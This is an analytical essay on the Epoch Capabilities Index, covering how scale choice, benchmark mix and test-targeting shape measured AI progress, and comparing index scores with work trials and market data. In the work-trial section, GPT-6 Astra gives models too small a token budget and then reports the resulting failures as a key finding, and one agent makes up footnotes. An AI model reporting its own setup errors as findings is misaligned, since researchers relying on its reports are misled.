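Predictions about particular tests also don't depend on how the scale is numbered. A model at the level of o3-mini should solve about three-quarters of the Mock AIME problems whether we call that level 140, 2.3 or anything else. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a related post, recommends relying on this kind of information and tracking specific milestones instead of combining them into one number.

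The compute an older recipe needs to match a newer one does not depend on the index's units, and it is the most useful such finding for the economics of training. Suppose the older recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a level that the newer one reaches with 10²⁴. The two models score the same as each other on every order-preserving rescaling of the index, so the newer recipe's tenfold saving holds on all of them. If the saving grows to twentyfold at a higher level, the newer recipe's advantage increases with compute, and this also holds on every such rescaling. Davidson asks AI companies to publish this kind of measurement.

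Published estimates of algorithmic progress meet this standard only in part. Ho and colleagues based their sixfold figure on the slope within the Llama families, so it depends on a one-unit gain requiring the same multiple of compute near the frontier as lower down. Their direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute relies less on the units but still depends on them. They counted two models as matched if both fell within a band 0.3 raw units wide. At their average slope, the width of that band corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute, as much as a year of the progress they were trying to measure.

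Even if points on the index differ in size, we can compare how fast two groups of models improved, as long as both cross the same range. In the September 2026 data, OpenAI went from 142.7 with o1 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in just under eight months. Anthropic covered nearly the same range, from 143.0 with Claude Opus 4 to 150.0 with Claude Opus 4.5, in about six. The difference is still weak evidence, since an error of a point and a half in one score could shift a crossing by a month or more.

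The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models fails this test. The non-reasoning frontier runs from 126.2 to 137.6 and the reasoning frontier from 136.6 to 162.5. They share only about one point of the scale because Epoch AI, for simplicity, counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The finding that reasoning models improved at 14 points a year and non-reasoning models at 6 therefore relies on points above 137 being worth about as much as points below it. Avoiding this would require a non-reasoning series that continued well past 137 or a reasoning series that started well below it.

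Statements about halves, multiples and equal steps on the index do not hold when it is converted to a different scale. For example, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the raw index, but only about 15 percent of the way when the conversion formula is used to express the scores in minutes.

The same is true of the claim that gains per tenfold increase in compute are constant, falling or rising. As long as more compute makes a model better, the gains will be equal on some order-preserving scale, shrink on another and grow on a third. More models and better benchmarks can't remove this choice of scale. Even the milder claim that each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before depends on the scale. It holds for the time horizon, which grows 4.2-fold when compute grows tenfold, but not for the square of the time horizon, which grows about 18-fold.

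The disagreement over GPT-5 was partly about which scale to use. Compared with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was much smaller on MMLU and about 1.6 times as large on the 2025 index. Lewis puts it at about 30 times as large in minutes of time horizon. Choosing one of these as the real size of the step requires a reason from outside the scores, such as how much a longer task or a correct answer is worth to users.

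## Can the choice of benchmarks bend the curve?

Choosing a scale settles how to space its points, but a model's position on it still depends on tests, and the tests keep changing. Benchmark makers write questions that current models mostly fail and the next few might solve, and when models catch up, somebody writes a harder set. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the ECI, the group looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. If a new test is badly aligned with the older ones, models can seem to have improved suddenly when they haven't.

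*A benchmark is a sensor* compares each test to a sensor with a limited range:

uncertainty in capability = noise in the score ÷ gradient of the curve

In the essay's example, a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 puts a model at about 161.6 ECI points, give or take 0.75. A score of 95 percent puts it at 176, and the margin widens to 4 points either way because the curve is about a fifth as steep there. Even the wider margin can understate the error, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, which implies about 180 points by the same calculation, but its index score, lowered by its other results, was between 166 and 169.

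So different tests determine the scores in different parts of the index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests in the current fit. Fourteen of them, mostly older tests of language, knowledge and commonsense such as MMLU and HellaSwag, help place early models but can hardly separate recent ones. Many of the newer tests cover mathematics, programming or long tasks on a computer, and early models would fail nearly all of them.

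### How new tests can imitate a change of pace

Suppose capability rises by one unit a year. An old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A new test has a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 2, because its questions are more alike in difficulty. An analyst wrongly assumes that the new test's slope is also 1, and relies on the new test from year 3 on.

| Year | True capability | Old test | New test | Analyst's estimate |
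|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 2% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 12% | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 88% | 8 |

The analyst uses the year-2 model to link the two tests. Its 88 percent on the old test puts its capability at 2. Its 2 percent on the new test seems to put it 4 units below that test's difficulty, so the analyst places the new test at 6 instead of 4. From then on, the analyst counts every capability gain measured on the new test as twice its true size, and progress seems to speed up in year 3. The old test is unlikely to expose the error. The analyst's estimate of 4 for the year-3 model implies a score of 98 percent on the old test, and the model scored 95, but a three-point miss is well within the noise of real data.

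With the right slope, the analyst would have found steady progress. Steeper tests are therefore harmless as long as the fit estimates their slopes correctly. If the analyst instead took the new test's slope to be 1 when it was really 0.5, every gain would count for half its true size, and a doubling of the pace would look like steady progress.

The analyst's mistake also makes the new test seem harder than it is. Ho and colleagues suspect this has happened with the newest tests in their own fit. Wrong answer keys also make a test seem harder. Epoch AI found errors in 43 percent of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, and now rescales the scores to allow for them. A raw score of 27 percent becomes 47 percent, so the test was much closer to the models' level than it first appeared.

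A change in the subjects that benchmarks test can bend the curve even when every slope is right. Suppose models improve by 3 units a year at mathematics and coding, and by 1 unit a year at everything else. A single index behaves roughly like an average of the two. If a quarter of the informative tests are about mathematics and coding, the index rises by 1.5 units a year. If that share grows to three-quarters, the index rises by 2.5 units a year, which is two-thirds faster, although models are improving no faster in either area.

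If the share of mathematics and coding fell from three-quarters to a quarter instead, progress in those skills would have to speed up from 3 units a year to 7 to keep the index rising at 2.5. A large acceleration in them could then go unnoticed.

### Are the newer tests steeper?

Lewis suspects that changes like these explain at least part of the break that Epoch AI dates to spring 2024. He finds that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. They are about twice as steep without regularization, which pulls all the slopes towards zero. The number of benchmarks also rose sharply around that time, and most of the new ones tested mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models are strongest.

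These figures show that the two generations of tests differ, but they don't show that the index exaggerates recent progress. A steeper fitted slope makes each percentage point count for less capability, so the fit already corrects for the steepness it estimates, though the correction may be too small. If the newer tests were twice as steep as the older ones but their fitted slopes were only 1.5 times as steep, gains measured on them would be a third too large. Correcting for this would lower Epoch AI's estimate of the pace after the break from 15.5 ECI points a year to about 12, against 8.3 before it, and the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4. This calculation is rough because relaxing the penalty would also change the capability estimates.

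Epoch AI's November 2026 revision dropped the penalty, and the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 barely changed. This is some evidence that the penalty distorted the scores little, but the comparison leaves out weaker models, which matter for estimating the pace before the break.

The steepness could have two causes. Questions on the newer tests may be more uniform in difficulty, or the newer tests may depend more directly on whatever skill now separates the best models from the rest. The second cause would mean that what the index measures as "general capability" had shifted towards reasoning. Slopes for whole benchmarks can't distinguish these explanations, but results on individual questions might.

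Lewis also notes that larger differences in slope roughly go with larger breaks. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, shows no break. Epoch AI's mathematics index has only one benchmark from before 2024, MATH Level 5, whose slope is 30 to 40 percent lower than those of the later tests. The break in this index looks smaller than in the ECI. Lewis admits he may be seeing what he would like to see. With three indices to compare, many other differences could produce the same order.

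### A seam in METR's task suite

METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, which seems to confirm the break, but METR's suite is itself stitched together from sets of shorter and longer tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks are "atomic actions", single steps in software work that take a person seconds or minutes. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of longer programming, machine-learning and security tasks.

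A long task may separate models more sharply than a short one because it strings many steps together. If a model completes each step with probability p and all n steps must succeed, it finishes the task with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 95 to 98 percent adds three percentage points to the success rate on a one-step task. On a 20-step task, it raises the success rate from 36 to 67 percent. In log-odds, the rise on the 20-step task is about a third larger than on the one-step task, so the longer task has the steeper slope.

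METR fits one curve per model to all the tasks. If the long tasks have a steeper slope than the short ones, steady improvement would appear to speed up as models moved from short tasks to long ones. Lewis finds that progress did speed up at about the point where models had solved a quarter of the suite, which is where the short tasks end.

He has decent evidence that one slope doesn't fit both groups. METR's curves predict too much success on short tasks. And changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes *lowers* its time horizon by about 25 percent. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, so removing them makes it steeper and it drops to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

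That is a real flaw in the measurement, but we can't tell from it how much of the 2024 speed-up it produced. Reasoning models appeared about when the frontier was moving on to the longer tasks, so both explanations predict a bend in roughly the same place. METR could fit the HCAST tasks alone and look for a break within them, though the earliest models solved few of those. For now, the time horizon is weak confirmation of the ECI's break. The two measures also overlap more than they did, because METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

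### What the checks can rule out

In 95 percent of the 100 refits that Ho and colleagues ran on random selections of benchmarks, the yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 raw units, so no small group of benchmarks accounts for the overall pace. But a random selection has about the same mix of subjects and of old and new tests as the full set, so a bias shared by most of the newer tests would remain in every refit. The refits also tested the average pace, not the break. The 500 refits behind Epoch AI's September 2026 figures have the same limitation.

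Epoch AI's mathematics index is a better check on changes of subject. All its questions are mathematical, so a shift from general knowledge to mathematics can't explain its speed-up. Changes in slope still might, but Epoch AI fitted a separate slope to each question and used only a light penalty, under which 95 percent of the slopes fell within a factor of ten of the median. This allowed the newer questions to have much steeper slopes, so the break in mathematics probably doesn't come just from swapping tests. Whether it extends to other subjects is much less clear, and Epoch AI says it would like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

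A change in the tests should affect measured progress for all models, whereas reasoning training should affect only the models that had it. Progress among the best models without reasoning training also sped up in 2024, after a flat first year. Unless GPT-4's uncertain score explains this, something other than reasoning training must have caused it, such as the new benchmarks, better data or larger models. The same cause may account for some of the speed-up that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

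In April 2026, Anthropic ran a more direct test on the version of the index it fits to its own models, looking for a different bend in the run-up to Claude Mythos Preview. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose as the breakpoint. It then removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that this ratio was relatively stable. But it also concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method, and named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. It didn't publish the ratio for each family removed, so outsiders can't tell which families mattered most.

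Anthropic also refitted the index as it would have stood at each past release, using only the results available at the time, to guard against a bias in early scores. If the newest tests always seem too hard at first, every new frontier model will look like a leap at release and then fall back towards the trend as more results arrive. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so few could measure its ability precisely. The same could be true of Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November 2026, though so far Epoch AI has revised the leading models' scores from that autumn upward.

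Old and new tests usefully measure few of the same models, which makes all these problems harder to resolve. By the time a difficult new test appears, the models that can solve any of it have usually saturated the old ones. Estimates of both the slopes and the distance between the tests therefore depend on the few models with middling scores on both.

### One ability or several?

The more closely skills are correlated, the less it matters if benchmarks change subject. If a single ability explained every score, any mix of tests would measure it, and swapping tests would do little harm.

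In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal-components analysis on the data behind the ECI. Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores that is uncorrelated with the components before it. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others.

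The second component was much smaller, barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on tests of working with computers and software, and negative ones on tests of vision and hard mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while GPT-5 and other OpenAI models had the lowest.

The first component may be somewhat inflated. Burnham filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which tends to make models look more alike in their strengths than they are. And since developers improve most skills every year, even unrelated skills would rise together in data that cover several years. Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores: a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives performance on everything, and a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on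 each skill separately and do so because customers want them all. He takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

If the world is contingent, how fast the index rises depends heavily on which skills developers work on and which skills the tests cover. Skills could improve together for years and then improve at different rates as soon as developers' priorities diverged.

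Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had far more models to work with, over 4,000 from a public leaderboard of open models, and used answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures for the abilities behind the answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Structure | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Accuracy on held-out answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
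|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability plus one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the benchmark abilities correlated | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A model with separate abilities predicts the answers well but can't explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. A model with one general ability explains more of the correlation but predicts slightly worse. A model that combines the two does both well. The most flexible model fits the correlations best but predicts badly, which suggests that it has fitted noise.

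A single index is therefore a reasonable summary, but it leaves out what is specific to particular benchmarks, and this changes when the benchmarks do. Hardy and colleagues also found that answers to some questions stayed correlated even after accounting for every ability in the structure. Treating such questions as independent makes a score look more precise than it is.

Their results for model size are more encouraging for anyone who wants to measure returns to scale. On raw scores, the relationship between size and performance had a reliability of only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means that the relationship varied between benchmarks, contributors and types of model by nearly as much as its average strength. For the general ability, reliability was 0.97. The leaderboard consists largely of open models and modified copies of them, so the result may not carry over to the frontier. It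 does suggest that a general scale is a better basis for estimating returns than any one benchmark, which is also the premise of stitched indices. (A later project, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, fits four abilities instead of one.)

Differences between developers also suggest that the choice of benchmarks matters. Ho and colleagues' index underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the same relative strength in software across most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics had narrowed to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Adding more software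 tests to the index would raise Claude models relative to their rivals, and would raise the frontier whenever a Claude model held the record.

The general ECI barely covers some skills. It includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so a large gain in hacking ability would hardly change a model's score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* separately combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance at turning software flaws into working attacks.

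### Training for the test

Developers can also bend the curve by training for the tests. The crudest case is contamination, in which the questions or close copies of them end up in the training data and the model reproduces memorized answers. Targeted training instead uses tasks of the same kind as those in the test. It produces a real skill, though perhaps a narrower one than the score suggests.

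An index dilutes the effect of contamination in a single test. If a model has ten equally informative scores and a leak inflates one of them by 20 ECI points, its index score rises by about 2 points. Optimizing for many tests at once is more serious, since no unaffected scores would remain to offset the inflation. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimize for benchmarks and that the index will then overestimate some models. It limits another distortion, selective reporting, by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. That protection is weakest for the older tests, most of which rely on developers' own figures. If early models' scores are too high as a result, the index understates how much models have improved since.

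Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect of targeting. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one leading developer had published a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similar in difficulty, and estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 raw units higher on the benchmarks that developers report, equal to two or three months of progress or about 3 ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference could easily be chance.

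A 3-point gap that opened over two years would have added 1.5 points a year to the measured pace. The break in 2024 added about 7, so such targeting could explain only a small part of it. But publishing a benchmark score is only weak evidence that a developer trained for that benchmark. A developer who trained a model on programming tasks in general would have raised its scores on both groups of benchmarks, and the comparison would miss that. The earlier finding that leading models hardly memorized GSM8K is also limited because it covers only one old mathematics test. Neither result covers the models of 2026, whose developers have invested heavily in practice tasks for particular industries.

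### Holding the tests fixed

A cleaner check would use the same benchmarks on both sides of the break. Epoch AI could select benchmarks on which several frontier models from before spring 2024, and several from after it, scored between 10 and 90 percent. It could refit the index on those alone and look for the break again, then repeat this with one subject removed at a time. If new benchmarks caused the break, it should disappear on the fixed set. If mathematics and coding caused it, removing either should shrink it, and removing any other subject should make it larger.

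Nobody seems to have published this check for the public index. Epoch AI offers versions of the index for single subjects, but they can't serve as the check. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that they take each test's slope and difficulty from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. By construction, scores in both mathematics and software then rise at the general index's overall pace. These versions can show that a model is better at mathematics than at other subjects, but not whether progress in mathematics as a whole has sped up more.

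OTIS Mock AIME allows a small version of the check, since one test has the same questions and the same slope throughout. These are the log-odds of the scores given earlier for four OpenAI models:

| Step | Score | Rise in log-odds | Time between releases | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1% to 6% | 1.8 | 17 months | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 6% to 73% | 3.7 | 4 months | 10 |
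| o1 to GPT-5 | 73% to 91% | 1.3 | 8 months | 2.1 |

The jump between GPT-4o and o1 is far too large to be noise, and a change of tests can't have caused it. Progress also seems to have been faster after the jump than before it, but that comparison is unreliable because GPT-4's score of 1 percent is based on very few correct answers.

WeirdML also has a fixed set of tasks, and its trend shows no break. Together, the two tests suggest that the speed-up was real in competition mathematics but smaller, or absent, in some other kinds of work. If so, the size of the break in the general index depends on how many of its tests resemble each of these two. Checking this would require running more of the 2023 models on newer tests of medium difficulty, especially outside mathematics and programming.

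## Do gains on the index appear outside benchmarks?

Using the same tests throughout can show that models got better at contest mathematics, but not that the improvement is useful to anyone. Epoch AI fits its index only to test scores. If most benchmarks leave out the same part of real work, the index leaves it out too, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't fix that.

There is good reason to expect such a gap. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that benchmarks have to be quick and automatic to run, which limits them to tidy tasks with a definite end. OpenAI's GDPval was a costly attempt to do better, and hundreds of experts helped to build its realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched those experts soon after the benchmark came out, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. The index also tracks METR's time horizons closely, but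 those are measured on a set of test tasks too.

People tend to infer from the index that a model with a higher score will do useful work better. They also tend to infer that equal increases in score bring equal practical gains, so that going from 150 to 160 helps users as much as going from 140 to 150. The first inference could easily be true even if the second is false.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

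In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three of his own work tasks. They had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write a newsletter article from supplied data, and copy a finished article onto two websites. All three attempts failed. The rebuilt website worked but gave wrong predictions. After about forty comments, the newsletter article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. On the copying task, which takes Ho about two hours, one agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

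In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded this into a larger trial that October. They gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. As Mantell and Stewart describe it, each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers graded the results against the list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

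Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Epoch AI would have rejected any of this work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it.

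As with tasks that have many steps, improvement matters most when scores are already high. If a task has 20 requirements and failures are independent, a model that meets each requirement 90 percent of the time produces a faultless result 12 percent of the time, and one that meets each 99 percent of the time does so 82 percent of the time. Even if real failures cluster, the average score can rise a lot before people can stop checking the work.

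Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing a task that models can do lowers the average, so the trial understates how much of Epoch AI's work models can take over.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report to 17 November, eight days after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. That model scored 174 on the index, about 8 points above Fable 5.1's October score, a gain equal to more than half a year of progress at the pace of reasoning models. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the standard, but a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how much closer the models came. Both trials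 also cover only a few kinds of work at one small research organisation.

### People on the index

Placing people on the index is another way to give it some meaning outside benchmarks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and refitted the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treating groups of people as extra AI models. GPT-5 scores 2.81 raw units in this fit, slightly more than in the original paper.

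| Group | Estimated capability (raw units) | When frontier models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, in this fit |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

Most of these groups have only two to four scores each. The top performer's position is based on two scores, 90 percent on GeoBench (the photograph-locating test) by the best human player and 90 percent on competition mathematics by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best AI models score 98 or 99 percent on similar mathematics problems, so the mathematics score can hardly explain a position 1.7 units above GPT-5. The top performer's lead, and therefore the 2027 forecast, probably depends mainly on the GeoBench score.

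The order of the groups also depends on leaving out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average human came out above the domain expert. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common sense, which is easy for people but has been hard for AI models, and had mostly tested specialists and generalists on difficult science. On GPQA Diamond, for example, people with doctoral training in another field scored 22 percent, slightly below chance. The fit estimates difficulty largely from AI models' scores, so a good score on a common-sense test produces a high capability estimate.

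### Four axes instead of one

A single number can't describe both a person who finds visual puzzles easy and graduate chemistry impossible, and a model with the opposite profile. At the end of August 2026, the same lab produced a Bayesian version of the index with four skills. Its expected score has this form:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + a₃S₃ + a₄S₄ − D)

S₁ to S₄ are the four skills of a model or a group of people. The weights a₁ to a₄ set how much each skill counts on a particular benchmark, and D and g are again the benchmark's difficulty and the score from guessing. The researchers named the skills after the tests that depended on them most.

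| Skill | Tests that define it | Best AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every group |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
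| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA | Unknown, because nobody has run the defining tests on recent models |

The probability that models lead humans in science is 85 to 95 percent, depending on the human group. The best model scored 95 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 81 percent for experts in the relevant fields, and 81 against 43 on the chemistry test. But on this axis every model since 2023 is above all the human groups. That includes GPT-4, which scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond, about half the experts' score. The researchers themselves think the axis reflects broad recall across many subjects more than the ability to do science. A model gets credit for chemistry, biology and physics, whereas each expert knows one of them well.

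The results for fluid intelligence and agentic skill are less stable. Only 6 percent of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker, so many combinations of skills fit the data equally well. To get consistent axes, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. With those assumptions, the four-skill version predicted missing scores much better than a one-skill version, but the ten runs still disagreed. Six runs placed the best models above the average human on fluid intelligence, and the other four placed them below. Those four also projected that models were about to pass every human group on agentic tasks, while the other six projected that this would not happen until mid-2027.

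The date at which AI reaches "expert level" depends heavily on the scale used. On a single scale, that date is 2025. On separate scales for four skills, models passed experts in science by 2023 but won't match them on abstract puzzles until about spring 2027, if the results of most runs are correct and the trend holds.

### Expert scores and experts' jobs

A reader of the first version of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's analysis objected that its claims were in one sense plainly untrue, since average people, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The reader thought the results showed instead that AI could do increasingly complex tasks. The lab had itself warned that benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long stretches of repeated revision, so a model that scores as well as an expert can't necessarily replace one.

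Employment alone is a poor test, because companies adopt new tools slowly and a job can remain after many of its tasks are automated. Ho gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast. If a model became better than the staff at preparing questions, the hosts would still have to follow the conversation and ask good questions on the spot. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites polling that shows people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

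The work trials support the reader's objection regardless of how slowly AI is adopted, because they gave models single tasks and judged the results. At roughly 23 ECI points per raw unit, the committee of experts would be near 154 on Epoch AI's scale. Fable 5.2 is about 20 points higher and still did not meet the standard for one employee. The conversion between the two fits is rough, but only a large error would eliminate the 20-point gap.

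Part of the reason may be that the four-skill formula takes a weighted sum of skills, so a model's strength at science can make up for weakness at long tasks. In research, knowing a great deal does not make up for misreading a failed experiment. The lab also tried a version in which each benchmark required all of its skills at once, but the fit did not converge.

Even enthusiasts acknowledge the gap between benchmark results and real work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, considered whether Fable 5.2 is artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and answered "almost". He added that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

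### Does the ranking carry over?

The evidence better supports the claim that the index ranks models in roughly the right order. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives acceptance rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked these three models in the same order on long office projects in June 2026, with the open model GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was also well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the ECI. In Epoch AI's October trial, open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the leading closed models handled best.

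Sales are another check, because buyers have their own money at stake. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line. They built their own capability scale with item response theory, using test results from Artificial Analysis, and set GPT-4o at zero. One unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models on sale are spread. They then estimated:

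ln(model's share ÷ outside share) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other factors

The outside share covers free and untested models, and the other factors include speed, the developer and the week. The estimate of θ is 2.74, so at the same price, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share of use by e^2.74, or about 15. The result was similar with different sets of benchmarks. A capability scale built from test scores therefore does identify the models that people choose. Some buyers may just follow published test scores, but they can switch very easily if a model disappoints them. About half of the marketplace's categorized use is programming, and the marketplace doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or the developers' own consumer apps.

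The order is much less reliable for models that are close together. In late October, GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI, but the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's own work. In Lee's earlier analysis, GPT-6 Astra led overall but trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 points on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but was poor at software engineering. For someone choosing between two leading models, the kind of work probably matters more than a few index points.

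### What a step is worth

The second conclusion, that equal steps bring equal practical gains, has little support and some evidence against it. The Remote Labor Index counts projects good enough to sell, which has a plain meaning outside the test. A reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues gives GPT-5's original rate as 1.7 percent. The index scores below are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

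| Model | ECI | Projects accepted | Percentage points gained per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1.7% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% | 2.5 |

Each ECI point between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 brought almost five times as many additional accepted projects as each point between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two later models also had better agent software than GPT-5, which probably inflated the first gain and made the contrast look smaller. The index scores are uncertain, but even if the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were 6 points, the second gain per point would still be three times the first. This doesn't show that the index is spaced wrongly, because acceptance rates that followed a logistic curve would show the same pattern near the bottom of the curve. But a client counting finished projects saw much faster progress than the index scores suggest.

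The size of the gain also depends on how much of a task has to be right. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 came first on office projects set by Artificial Analysis but fully completed only 3 percent of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model reached 50 percent. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A user who can spot and fix such mistakes benefits much earlier than one who needs finished work. Kelly and colleagues likewise found differences between models that had seemed nearly equal when they scored easy questions more strictly.

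Sales data can't measure the value of a step on the index, because a model's share depends on its rivals. If every model gained one standard deviation at unchanged prices, their relative shares would stay the same under the equation, even if each model had become far more useful. Conversely, a typical frontier model loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks and keeps about 4 percent of its original share after a year, although it answers questions as well as it did on its first day. Zhang and colleagues attribute four-fifths of the loss to newer models from other companies. The equation also assumes that each standard deviation multiplies a model's share by the same factor everywhere on the scale, so a good fit isn't independent evidence that the steps are equal.

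Users switch to new models much faster for some uses than for others. A frontier model loses half its share of programming in about nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation doesn't decline at all. All three kinds of buyer see the same new models and rising scores, but people who need translations seem to gain little from switching. A general index doesn't reflect these differences because it gives each new model a single score for all uses.

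The estimates of θ and λ (0.69) almost certainly overstate how much more buyers would pay for a better model. They imply that a model one standard deviation more capable could cost about 50 times as much and keep the same share. The estimate of λ comes mainly from comparing cheap models with expensive ones, and expensive models may have advantages that the capability scale misses, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Zhang and colleagues also note that such low sensitivity is inconsistent with their model of how companies set profitable prices. If λ were 1.5, the better model could cost about 6 times as much.

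Their estimate of how fast prices fall is more dependable. For a given level of capability, speed and other features, the price dropped by 71 percent a year between early 2024 and October 2026. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, so the fall came from new models that offered more for the money. The average price buyers paid fell by only 17 percent a year, which means they took much of the improvement as better models rather than lower prices. A new model that matches last year's best at under a third of the price does not raise the index's frontier score, though for many users it may be worth more than a few extra points at the top.
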